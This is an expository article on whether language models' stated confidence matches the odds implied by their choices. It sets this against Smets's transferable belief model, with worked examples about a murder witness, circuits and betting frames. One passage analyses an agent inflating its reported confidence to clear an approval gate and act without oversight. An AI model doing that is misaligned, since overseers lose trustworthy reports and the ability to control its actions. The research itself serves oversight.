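# Credal and pignistic levels in AI self-reports: does a model's stated uncertainty match the odds implied by its actions?

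## Stated confidence, implied odds and how each is measured

Asked how confident it is in an answer, a language model will usually give a number or a phrase such as "very likely". The same model also makes choices under uncertainty: it answers or declines, takes a bet or refuses it, goes ahead with a task or checks with a person first. Each choice makes sense at some probabilities and not at others, so an observer can work backwards from the choice to the probability the model seems to be acting on, and compare it with the stated one. Philippe Smets, a theorist of reasoning under uncertainty, called the level at which an agent holds its beliefs *credal* and the level at which it turns them into probabilities for a decision *pignistic*, from the Latin *pignus*, a bet. Comparing a model's stated confidence with its choices raises three easily confused questions: whether the report is accurate,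 whether it agrees with the choices, and whether a disagreement between the two is a mistake.

### The break-even threshold

Suppose a model says it is 80% sure that a claim is true, and someone then offers it bets on the claim, with points as the stakes. A bet gains the model G points if the claim is true and loses it L points if the claim is false. If the model gives the claim probability p, the expected value of the bet (the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities) is

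pG − (1 − p)L.

Refusing is worth zero. Accepting is therefore the better choice when pG is larger than (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even threshold, the probability at which accepting and refusing come out equal.

The first bet risks 2 points to gain 1, so its threshold is 2/3, or about 0.67, and the model accepts. The second risks 3 points to gain 1, so its threshold is 0.75, and the model refuses. If the model is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about expected points, these choices imply a probability between 0.67 and 0.75, which is below its stated 0.80. At 0.80, the refused bet was worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and the model should have kept accepting bets until the stake reached 4 points. Further offers with stakes between 2 and 3 points would narrow the interval.

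Experiments on language models set up this threshold in different ways. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offer bets that gain r points or lose 1, so the threshold is 1/(r + 1). In their example, a model seems to contradict itself by putting an event at 60% but turning down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, where the threshold is 33%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give 1 point for a right answer, take away k points for a wrong one and give nothing for "I don't know", so a model should answer only if its confidence is above k/(1 + k). In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), *Act or Escalate?*, a model either acts on its own prediction or passes the case to a person, and a wrong action may cost four times as much as passing it on. Compared with passing it on, acting correctly then saves 1 unit and acting wrongly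 costs 3 more, so this is the same 3-to-1 bet, with a threshold of 75%.

Two choices are weak evidence because language models pick their words partly at random, and a model can accept an offer on one run and refuse the same offer on the next. Smolin and Wilder therefore collect many choices and locate the threshold at the probability where the model takes the action half the time, as do DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

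### From expected value to expected utility

People inferred beliefs from bets long before language models existed. Consider a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an exercise in which someone believes in rain to degree 0.8 and can buy the ticket for £0.70. Given that belief, the expected gain is £0.10. The buyer would gain £0.30 if it rains and lose £0.70 if it doesn't, so the purchase breaks even at a degree of belief of 0.7, which matches the price. The statistician Bruno de Finetti used this link to define degree of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* restates his definition, your degree of belief in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens.

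The definition requires stakes to be worth the same to the agent in every outcome. Money doesn't meet this requirement, because a thousand pounds matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists and philosophers therefore distinguish an outcome's payoff from its utility, a number for how much the agent values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard rule of rational choice as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Another exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows how much difference the distinction can make. A person owns £1, values wealth by its logarithm, and has a belief of 0.50 in rain. They can pay £0.40 for a ticket that returns £1 if it rains. In money, the threshold is 0.40, so the ticket looks worth buying. In utility, a win adds about 0.47 and a loss takes away about 0.51, so the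 threshold is 0.51/(0.47 + 0.51), or about 0.52, and the person is right to refuse. An observer who counted only pounds would wrongly infer from the refusal that the person's belief in rain was at most 0.40.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had a general formula for this in 1926. Suppose an agent is indifferent between keeping what it has, A, and a gamble that yields B if the claim is true and C if it is false. Its degree of belief in the claim is then

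P = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C)),

where u is utility. The top line is what the agent stands to lose and the bottom line is the gain and the loss together, so this is L/(G + L) with utilities in place of points.

For the model in the opening example, the interval from 0.67 to 0.75 depends on an assumption about how much the model values points, which exist only in its instructions. A risk-averse model that believed the claim to degree 0.80 could also refuse the 3-to-1 bet. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when a choice was presented as a bet than when it was presented as a plain decision rule. The strongest models showed little of this difference. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it is an error, since risk aversion would also explain it.

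### Three measures of a model's confidence

*Stated confidence*, also known as verbal confidence, is the confidence a model reports when asked. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that it needs only the text the model writes and adds little computation to a query. Models tend to give high, round figures, and the figures can drift towards what the user seems to prefer. Lin and colleagues also worry that, because a model produces its confidence reports in much the same way as any other text, the reports may match its success rate over many questions without showing its internal state on any one of them.

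*Token-probability confidence* is measured without asking the model how confident it is. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among them. A researcher with access to these probabilities can see how strongly the model favoured its answer. For answers of several tokens, the usual score is an average that does not penalise length. A variant shows the model its own answer and measures the probability it gives to the word "True". One problem is that the probabilities belong to particular wordings, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability between them even though they are the same answer.

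Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models on four sets of questions. They held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. The average token-probability score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. For stated confidence that chance was 0.702 throughout, so stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt. This partly explains why earlier comparisons of the two methods disagree.

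*Repeated sampling* puts the same question to the model many times and counts how often it gives the most common answer. Eight matching answers in ten runs would give a confidence of 0.8. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Sampling works on any model that returns text, but ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain. Actions are harder to group than answers because two differently worded database queries can return identical results.

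The three measures can each give a different figure for the same answer. A bet that does not match the stated 0.80 may still match the token probability or the sampling share, and an experimenter who collects only one measure will not know whether it matches the others.

### Words such as "likely"

Models often express confidence in words, which have to be translated into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers for the expressions in between. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people, who are themselves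 split over that word, and the models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" as more probable than people do. A patient who hears that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore take the risk to be smaller than the model's number implies. There is weak evidence that the gap is wider for negative words than for positive ones (about 2 points, at the edge of statistical significance). In a second test, the models turned a number into a word and, in a separate query, the word back into a number. GPT-5.5's second number differed from the original by 4.5 points on average. Mistral-7B, a small model, was off by 27, which is worse than answering 50 every time. The study used one wording of the question and ten runs per word, and its human averages are decades old.

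A model that knows what "likely" means may still use it poorly to describe its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, attach such words to their answers, then converted the words to numbers with a table built from human ratings. The numbers separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, though often less well than token probabilities did. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the numbers did worse than chance. When a model says "likely" and then refuses a bet, the apparent mismatch may come from how the word is interpreted, so tests of whether stated confidence matches choices are more reliable when the model states its confidence as a number.

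### Calibration and consistency

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it puts at 80% are true. Models can be badly calibrated. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment with earlier chatbots in which Gemini expected to identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one, and afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14. Even a perfectly calibrated model may give no help in telling its good answers from its bad ones, for example if it is right 80% of the time and says "80%" to everything.

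Measuring belief-action consistency, the match between what a model says and what it chooses, requires a choice separate from the model's answer. Ordinary question answering doesn't include one. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), a study of models playing under hidden information, points out that the stated belief and the scored answer then come through the same channel, so consistency can't be measured. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the model answers and gives its confidence, then sees its answer again and either commits to it or says "I don't know". The experimenters compared the same confidence figures with the decision to commit and with whether the answer was correct, and found that the figures tracked the decision more closely.

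A model can have either property without the other. For example, four risk-neutral models might each answer 100 questions, report 80% confidence every time, and be able to bet on every answer at the 3-to-1 stakes above. Since 80% is over the 75% threshold, a consistent model would accept every bet.

| Right answers | Bets | Calibrated? | Consistent? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | accepts all | yes | yes | +20 |
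| 80 | refuses all | yes | no | 0 |
| 60 | accepts all | no | yes | −60 |
| 60 | refuses all | no | no | 0 |

The model that overstates its accuracy and refuses to bet has neither property, but it finishes 60 points ahead of the model that overstates its accuracy and bets accordingly, because its choices suit its real success rate better than its stated confidence does. A mismatch between stated confidence and choices therefore doesn't show which of the two is wrong.

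A study by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju shows that knowing how sure a model is does not tell an observer how sure it needs to be before it acts. They told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded how often each one passed the case to a person. They then withheld that figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it still did so. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, when average accuracy in the study was between 75% and 80%, but it preferred to pass cases on even at very high accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimate was close on average, 80% against a true 78%, and it went ahead at anything above about 53%. Its errors on individual tasks cancelled out, ranging from 38 points too low on loan applications to 27 too high on spotting toxic comments. These estimates come from behaviour, not from anything the models said, so they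 cannot show whether a model's words match its choices.

### When permission to act depends on the report

Designers of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often use confidence to decide what an agent may do alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which a person is brought in if the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) discusses the same mechanism for AI systems that prescribe drugs, where an agent with low confidence stops and sends the case to a clinician, and includes a survey question about who should set the threshold.

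If the threshold applies to stated confidence, calibration matters most. A calibrated model can then be safe even if its own choices don't match its reports, because the threshold determines whether it acts. Wang and colleagues found models that almost never declined to answer, however heavy the penalty for errors, but scored better when the experimenters applied the threshold to their stated confidence. If the developer instead lets the model decide when to request help, calibrated reports offer little protection unless the model also acts on them. An overconfident but consistent model is the hardest to catch, because its stated confidence clears the threshold and an overseer will find no conflict between its reports and its actions.

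A gate that lets an agent act without approval when its reported confidence is high enough can distort those reports. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse an agent whose training rewards both accurate confidence and acting without approval. Suppose its true chance of success is 0.80 and the gate opens at 0.90. Under the Brier score, a standard penalty equal to the squared error, raising the report to 0.90 increases the expected penalty by 0.1², or 0.01. If acting alone is worth 1 on the same scale, the gain from inflating the report is a hundred times the added penalty. Lovén and colleagues prove that no such agent can be simultaneously as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous if some tasks are beyond what it can reliably do. The proof covers only systems that gain from autonomy, so it does not apply to a model answering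 trivia questions. Where it does apply, the inflated report agrees with the resulting action, so only a record of outcomes, and not a consistency check, can reveal the inflation. Halving the inflation roughly quadruples the number of cases an overseer needs to detect it.

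## Smets's two levels: beliefs for reasoning and probabilities for betting

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its bets is useful only if the two numbers should be equal or some rule connects them. They should be equal if a degree of belief is defined as a betting price, as de Finetti defined it. In Smets's theory, by contrast, an agent with incomplete evidence can report support of 0.7 for a claim and bet on it as though its probability were 0.85, without being mistaken in either. A fixed formula connects the two numbers, so only some mismatches are consistent with the theory.

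### Where the theory came from

Smets came to the subject through medical diagnosis. In *Papers on Belief Functions and Uncertainty*, an annotated list of his publications, Smets (2005) traces one of the theory's main rules to his 1978 thesis on how doctors diagnose. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, requires a doctor to have a probability for each disease before looking at the patient's symptoms. Smets's rule also works when the doctor has no basis for those probabilities.

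The mathematics Smets used dates from 1967, when the statistician Arthur Dempster developed it to study upper and lower limits on probabilities. Glenn Shafer used it in a 1976 book to describe degrees of belief, and later writers called everything that used this mathematics "Dempster–Shafer theory". Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, objected that the name hides differences between theories, above all in how they revise beliefs. He called his own version the transferable belief model. *The Transferable Belief Model* (Smets and Kennes, 1994) is its standard presentation and uses belief functions at the credal level and probability functions at the pignistic level.

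The usual argument for representing beliefs by probabilities starts from bets. If an agent's betting prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets on which the agent loses whatever happens. In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1990), Smets granted that Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty by probabilities, had shown that coherent decisions require a probability function. But the betting argument applies to beliefs only if an agent's prices are its beliefs, a premise built into de Finetti's definition. Smets rejected that premise because an agent can hold beliefs that never show in its behaviour. For example, someone can have an opinion about who committed a murder without ever having to convict anyone or bet on the verdict. On his view, betting arguments show that an agent needs probabilities when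 it makes a decision, but they don't settle how it should represent its evidence until then.

Separating the two levels creates a problem because nobody can observe a belief directly. Smets thought it useless to study beliefs without also studying decisions, because a theorist could then invent any numbers and nobody could check them. He therefore needed both an account of beliefs and a rule for turning them into betting probabilities. His account describes how an ideal agent should reason, not how people do reason. Smets allowed that the agent might be a robot or a piece of software.

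### Mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts with what Smets calls the frame of discernment, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. An ordinary probability function divides a total of 1 among the single possibilities, while a belief function can also give shares to sets of them. The share given to a set A is its *mass*, m(A). Mass on a set supports the claim that the truth is somewhere in the set, without favouring any member. A detective who learns only that the murderer was one of two brothers puts mass on the pair and none on either brother alone.

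The masses yield two totals for any claim A. The degree of belief in A, or support for it, adds up the masses of all the non-empty sets that lie wholly inside A:

bel(A) = Σ m(B), over every non-empty B contained in A.

The plausibility of A adds up the masses of all the sets that overlap A:

pl(A) = Σ m(B), over every B that shares a member with A.

Support therefore measures how far the evidence already establishes A. Plausibility also includes mass that could come to support A if the agent learned more. The support for A and the support for its denial can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is mass on sets that leave the question open. When all the mass is on single possibilities, support equals plausibility and the belief function is an ordinary probability function.

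Smets represents the other extreme, total ignorance, by putting the whole mass of 1 on the full list. Every narrower claim then has support 0 and plausibility 1. He argues for this with three slips of paper, A, B and C. Each has a sentence on it, exactly one sentence is true, and the agent doesn't know what the sentences are. By symmetry, each slip gets the same support, α. Smets adds that the agent has no more reason to believe "the true sentence is on A or B" than "it is on C", so the pair A-or-B also gets α. Support for a pair can't be less than the combined support for its members, so α must be at least 2α, which is possible only if α is 0.

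A Bayesian would object to the second step, because betting on two of the three slips is plainly better than betting on one. Smets can agree about the bet, since his formula for betting probabilities gives each slip 1/3 and the pair 2/3. But he denies that the agent has any evidence for the pair.

### One witness, two numbers

Smets's main example is a murder with one witness, who testifies that the killer is male. The person hearing the testimony judges the witness to be reliable to degree 0.7. If the witness is reliable, the killer is male. If not, the testimony is no guide to the killer's sex. The masses are therefore

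m({male}) = 0.7 and m({male, female}) = 0.3.

Only {male} lies wholly inside "male", so the support for a male killer is 0.7. Both sets overlap "male", so the plausibility of a male killer is 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which means that no evidence counts against it. For a female killer, the support is 0 and the plausibility is 0.3.

Now suppose that the listener has to bet. The bet requires a probability for each sex, so the 0.3 that leaves the question open has to be divided between them. Smets splits it equally, which gives 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85 for male and 0.15 for female. The listener's beliefs haven't changed, since the support of 0.7 and the betting probability of 0.85 both come from the same two masses.

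A Bayesian who initially thought that the killer was equally likely to be a man or a woman would also arrive at 0.85:

1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

The Bayesian counts the 0.15 that separates this figure from 0.7 as part of the belief. In Smets's account, the listener adds it only when they have to bet. He thought it would be relevant to belief only if some random process had picked the killer from a population that was half male, and no such process took place. He pointed out that a court can't convict a suspect just because most crimes are committed by a group the suspect belongs to.

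With two alternatives, the betting probability is halfway between the support and the plausibility. With more, it can be anywhere from one to the other, as long as the masses contain no outright conflict. The model in the first example of the previous section put a claim at 80%, but accepted and refused bets as though its probability were between 0.67 and 0.75. If the 80% was a degree of support, Smets's rule requires the model to bet at 0.80 or above, so separating the two levels doesn't explain its choices. If the 80% was a plausibility, the choices could be consistent with the rule. An ordinary request for a confidence figure doesn't specify which of the two the model should give.

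### Why not reason with the betting probabilities?

Smets defended the credal level against an objection he raised himself, that it is unnecessary because every decision uses probabilities in the end. He replied that the two levels can give different results when new evidence arrives. An agent that revises its masses and then calculates its betting probabilities will often bet differently from one that revises the betting probabilities directly.

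In a continuation of the murder case, the only male suspects are Phil and Tom. Adding one female suspect, Ann, lets us compare the two procedures. The testimony puts 0.7 on the pair {Phil, Tom} and leaves 0.3 on all three suspects. Splitting each mass equally gives betting probabilities of 0.45 for Phil, 0.45 for Tom and 0.10 for Ann. Then Phil turns out to have an alibi. Under Smets's rule, each mass transfers to the suspects who remain in its set, which is how the model got its name. The 0.7 now supports Tom alone, and the 0.3 is on Tom and Ann, so Tom's betting probability is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that had kept only its betting probabilities would remove Phil and rescale the others, giving Tom 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82.

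The difference can be much larger. In another of Smets's examples, one circuit in a piece of equipment has failed. It came from either factory A, which makes good circuits, or factory B, which makes worse ones. Suppose the support is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. A's circuits are green, B's are white or pink, and colour has nothing to do with failure. A sensor then shows that the broken circuit is not pink. Smets had put the 0.8 on the set {white, pink}, so all of it moves to white and the support for factory A stays at 0.2. A Bayesian who had divided the 0.8 equally between white and pink would be left with 0.2 for green and 0.4 for white, so the probability of factory A would rise to 1/3 after rescaling.

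Smets agreed with the Bayesian calculation for a case in which someone picks a circuit at random and bets on its colour. The breakdown involved no random draw, and the agent knew nothing about how often B's faulty circuits were white or pink. The agent needed the equal division only to bet on colours. If the agent treats it as information about the circuits, a report about colour becomes evidence about the factory.

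### The pignistic formula and its axioms

Smets called the rule that converts masses into betting probabilities the pignistic transformation. For a single possibility x, it is

BetP(x) = Σ m(A) / [ |A| × (1 − m(∅)) ], over every set A that contains x.

Here |A| is the number of members in A, and ∅ is the empty set. If the empty set has no mass, the formula divides each set's mass equally among its members. The result is an ordinary probability function, and if the agent's beliefs were already probabilities, the formula leaves them unchanged.

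Shafer didn't allow mass on the empty set, but Smets did, and used it to represent conflict between pieces of evidence. Suppose Tom, like Phil, turns out to have an alibi. The 0.7 that supported Tom moves to the empty set because it no longer supports anyone on the list, and the remaining 0.3 moves to Ann. Her betting probability is 0.3/(1 − 0.7) = 1, since she is the only suspect left to bet on. But the support for her guilt is only 0.3, and a conflict of 0.7 is a strong sign that the witness was wrong or that the killer was never on the list. The betting probability alone doesn't show this. It also exceeds Ann's plausibility, which is 0.3, and this can happen only when there is mass on the empty set.

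Equal division resembles the old principle of insufficient reason, by which alternatives get equal probabilities when nothing favours one over another. Smets's 1990 paper noted that he and others had already proposed extending the principle to belief functions on intuitive grounds, but that nobody had justified it. His later presentation derives the formula from three axioms:

- *Linearity.* If a belief function is a weighted average of two others, its betting probabilities are the same weighted average of theirs.
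- *Anonymity.* Relabelling the possibilities doesn't change their betting probabilities.
- *Impossible event.* An impossible event has a betting probability of 0.

The derivation is short if no mass is on the empty set. If an agent puts all its mass on one set, A, then everything outside A is impossible for it and gets probability 0. Swapping any two members of A leaves the masses unchanged, so by anonymity each member gets the same probability, 1/|A|. Any other belief function is an average of such cases, weighted by its masses. By linearity, its betting probabilities are the same weighted average of the betting probabilities in those cases, which is the formula.

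Few people would dispute anonymity or the impossible event axiom, and Smets called them "hardly arguable". The case for the formula therefore depends on linearity.

### Two friends and a drink

Smets supported linearity with a story about two friends, G and J, who will toss a fair coin to decide which of them visits tonight. The host wants to have the visitor's preferred drink ready but can buy only one of coke, wine and beer. Smets gives no figures, but simple ones show how the argument works. Suppose the host knows that G will want wine or beer, but not which, and knows nothing about J's tastes.

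The host can work out betting probabilities for each friend and then average them, because the coin is fair:

| | Coke | Wine | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|
| If G comes | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| If J comes | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/6 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The host can also form a belief about "the visitor" first and then convert it into betting probabilities. Averaging the two belief functions puts 0.5 on {wine, beer} and 0.5 on all three drinks. The pignistic formula then gives coke 0.5/3 = 1/6, and wine and beer 0.5/2 + 0.5/3 = 5/12 each. Both methods lead to the same purchase. Smets thought it reasonable to require this of any conversion rule, since the host has the same information either way. The requirement amounts to linearity.

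Other rules fail the test. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of the field, describes one that makes each possibility's probability proportional to its plausibility. This rule agrees with the table for each friend separately, so the average for coke is still 1/6. For "the visitor", however, the plausibilities are 0.5 for coke and 1 each for wine and beer, so the rule gives coke a probability of 0.5/2.5 = 1/5. Suppose someone offers the host a ticket for £0.18 that pays £1 if the visitor asks for coke. The ticket is worth about £0.17 using the average, so the host should refuse it, but £0.20 using the visitor's plausibilities, so the host should buy it.

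The story assumes that both calculations must agree and that the host's belief about the visitor is the average of the beliefs about G and J. A critic could attack either premise. Smets had argued for the second in 1990. He assumed that the combined belief in any claim depends only on the two separate beliefs in that claim, varies smoothly with them, rises whenever either of them rises, and equals them when they are equal. Several kinds of average meet these conditions. Smets also required the rule to give the right answer when the separate beliefs are ordinary probabilities, and only the plain weighted average does so. The proof uses very little of the theory of belief functions, and Smets concluded that the same conversion would work for any measure of belief on which a broader claim never gets less belief than a narrower one.

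Smets later tried to derive linearity from expected utility theory, which is more widely accepted. In *Decision Making in the TBM*, Smets (2005) argued that the requirement is "not ad hoc but unavoidable" for anyone who accepts that theory. Expected utility is a weighted average, so the value of the ticket before the coin toss must be the average of its values after heads and after tails. A conversion rule that breaks linearity can give the same ticket two values.

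*An Interval-Valued Utility Theory for Decision Making with Dempster-Shafer Belief Functions* (2019) describes the 2005 argument as "quite technical and not very compelling". It also shows that an agent who follows Smets's pignistic rule must value an envelope containing either £100 or nothing, with no further information about which, the same as a fair coin toss for £100. Someone who prefers the coin toss because its odds are known must reject either expected utility with a single probability function or Smets's method of deriving that function. Smets's claim in *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (1994) that any other betting probabilities would make the agent's bets irrational is therefore only as strong as the axioms. However, an agent who accepts all three axioms has no choice of conversion rule.

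### The guard and the two alarms

The formula divides a set's mass by the number of possibilities in the set, so the result depends on how finely the agent splits up the possibilities. Smets made this dependence explicit by requiring the agent to settle on a *betting frame*, the list of separate alternatives it can bet on, before computing betting probabilities. Two outcomes count as one alternative if every available bet must treat them alike.

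Smets gives the example of a guard in a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms come on. The manual explains that the first alarm means circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and that the second means circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard has never heard of either circuit, so all the belief mass is on {C1, C2} for circuit C and on {D1, D2, D3} for circuit D. The betting probability of C1 is 1/2, and that of D1 is 1/3.

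The guard then reads on the next page of the manual that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1. The two claims are now equivalent, but the guard's betting probabilities are still 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. Smets saw no contradiction, because he required equivalent claims to have equal support, and C1 and D1 both have support 0. The betting probabilities differ because a bet on circuit C divides the possibilities into two and a bet on circuit D divides them into three.

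A Bayesian with only one level must give equivalent claims equal probabilities, so at least one number has to change. Smets asked which one should change, and why, given that the guard knows nothing about either circuit. The Bayesian could reply that the difficulty comes from starting with equal probabilities in both cases, and that a guard who had thought about it would have seen that those probabilities depended on how the manual happened to list the states. The review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* treats this dependence as a defect, shared with the classical rule of giving every possibility equal weight. According to the review, Smets introduced the betting frame to avoid it.

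The guard's odds also appear to let someone make an easy profit by buying a bet on D1 at 1/3 and selling the guard a bet on C1 at 1/2. Smets's definition of the frame partly answers this. If both kinds of bet are available at once, the frame has to distinguish every combination on which stakes could differ, namely C1 with D1, C2 with D2, and C2 with D3. In this shared frame, C1 and D1 both get 1/3. The guard gives different odds only when the bets are separate, and whether that is good enough is one of the main disputes about the theory.

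The murder case has the same feature. When the frame distinguished only the killer's sex, the betting probability of a male killer was 0.85. With Phil, Tom and Ann as the frame, it was 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, although the testimony and the support of 0.7 were the same. With one male suspect and two female ones, it would be 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.80. Adding enough women to the list would bring it as close as one likes to 0.7, and adding enough men would bring it as close as one likes to 1. Smets used this to explain the interval between support and plausibility, which in his theory covers the betting probabilities that the agent would use in different frames. Many writers think the interval contains the agent's true but imperfectly known probability, but in his theory no such probability exists.

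An experimenter who infers a probability from bets therefore has to know which alternatives the agent was distinguishing. The same beliefs can produce different betting probabilities if the agent divides a question into five possible answers instead of two.

### From betting odds back to beliefs

An observer usually sees the bets and wants to know the beliefs. The pignistic formula converts beliefs into betting probabilities, but the observer generally can't work backward from those probabilities to the beliefs, because many different sets of masses produce the same ones.

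Two alternatives are enough to show this. Suppose the observer knows only that someone bets on a male killer at 0.85, and that no mass is on the empty set. Let s be the support for male, f the support for female, and c the mass that leaves the question open. The three add up to 1, and the formula requires s + c/2 = 0.85. Solving for the other two gives

c = 1.7 − 2s and f = s − 0.7.

Neither mass can be negative, so s can have any value from 0.7 to 0.85. Three of the possibilities are:

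| Support for male | Support for female | Mass left open | Plausibility of male | Betting probability of male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.85 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The first row describes the listener who has heard one fairly reliable witness. The last could describe someone who knows that the killer was picked at random from a group that was 85% male. They have very different evidence but would accept exactly the same bets. By Smets's standard, an agent that bets at 0.85 is consistent if it reports support of 0.7 or 0.8, but not if it reports 0.6 or 0.9.

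Dubois, Prade and Smets (2001), in *New Semantics for Quantitative Possibility Theory*, consider an observer who wants to adopt the beliefs of a fully reliable source but knows only the source's betting odds. Many belief functions could produce the same odds, so the observer has to choose one. The paper applies a principle of caution, which Smets also used elsewhere, that one should never assume more support than the information justifies. For example, if all we know about a colleague's beliefs over a, b and c is that the support is 0.3 for a and 0.5 for b-or-c, we should leave the remaining 0.2 on all three together. Applied to betting odds, the principle selects the least informative belief function that would produce them.

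Dubois and colleagues proved that this belief function is unique and gave a formula for it. List the possibilities in order of betting probability, from the highest, p₁, to the lowest, pₙ. Let Aᵢ be the set of the first i possibilities, and let pₙ₊₁ be 0. Then

m(Aᵢ) = i × (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁),

and no other set has any mass. The sets are nested, each inside the next. A belief function of this kind is called consonant, and its plausibilities are what the related theory of possibility calls degrees of possibility.

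For the murder case, p₁ is 0.85 for male and p₂ is 0.15 for female. The formula gives

m({male}) = 1 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.7

m({male, female}) = 2 × (0.15 − 0) = 0.3,

which are exactly the masses from the witness's testimony. It also recovers the host's beliefs about the visitor's drink. From betting probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, it puts 2 × (5/12 − 1/6) = 1/2 on {wine, beer} and 3 × 1/6 = 1/2 on all three drinks.

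"Least informative" needs a definition because there are several ways to compare belief functions. Dubois and colleagues use commonality, q(A), which is the total mass on A and on every larger set that contains it. High commonality means that a lot of mass is still on broad sets and could later move to narrower ones. In the murder case, the commonality is 1.7 − s for male, 1 − s for female and 1.7 − 2s for the pair. All three are highest when s is as low as possible, at 0.7. They also give a second proof based on the average size of the sets, weighted by their mass. That average is 1 + c here, and is highest, at 1.3, for the same belief function. Some other comparisons don't always give a single least informative belief function.

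A later journal article on the same result, *A definition of subjective possibility*, describes the reconstruction as the "least biased representation" of the agent's knowledge that fits its bets. This is a recommended assumption, and it can be wrong about a particular agent. Someone who knows that a coin is fair will bet on heads at 0.5, but the formula returns a mass of 0 on heads and 2 × 0.5 = 1 on {heads, tails}, which represents total ignorance. For the person who knew that the group was 85% male, it would return support of 0.7 when the true figure was 0.85. The formula worked for the witness and the drinks because the beliefs in those examples were already nested.

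Bets in a different frame can correct the error, but more bets on the same list of alternatives can't, since the betting probabilities already determine all of them. Dubois and colleagues mention that the transferable belief model gives its numbers a meaning by using several betting frames. Suppose both bettors learn that the suspects are two men and one woman, don't treat this as evidence about who did it, and now bet on individuals. The open mass then splits equally among the three suspects, so two thirds of it goes to the men. The listener who relied on the witness moves from 0.85 to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.90 on a male killer. The person who knew the 85% figure has no open mass to split and stays at 0.85. Under Smets's assumptions, an observer who sees both sets of bets can tell these two people apart without asking what they believe.

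## Objections to separating belief from betting

In Smets's first murder case, the person who hears the witness has support of 0.7 for the killer being male but bets on it at 0.85. This person has a single degree of belief, 0.85, on the view that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. Ramsey thought of a belief as a guide to action, so he measured its strength by what a person would do because of it. De Finetti went further and defined degree of belief as a betting price, so under his definition a person can't have a separate degree of belief that differs from the price.

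### The Dutch book argument

If degrees of belief are prices, there is a simple argument that they must obey the rules of probability. Suppose the listener used the supports as prices, and would buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the killer is male for £0.70, and a ticket that pays £1 if the killer is female for £0. An opponent could take both tickets for £0.70. One of them is certain to win, so the listener would pay out £1 and lose £0.30 whoever did it. If the listener used the plausibilities as prices instead, they would buy the two tickets for £1.00 and £0.30, collect only £1, and again lose £0.30. The betting probabilities, 0.85 and 0.15, add up to 1, so using them as prices allows neither of these sure losses.

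Prices that break the other rules of probability also allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss. In 1955 John Kemeny and Sherman Lehman proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss for someone whose prices obey the rules.

Smets accepted this argument as it applies to prices but denied that prices are beliefs. The argument also assumes that the listener buys and sells at the same price, an assumption the statistician Peter Walley later rejected.

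### Peter, Paul and Mary

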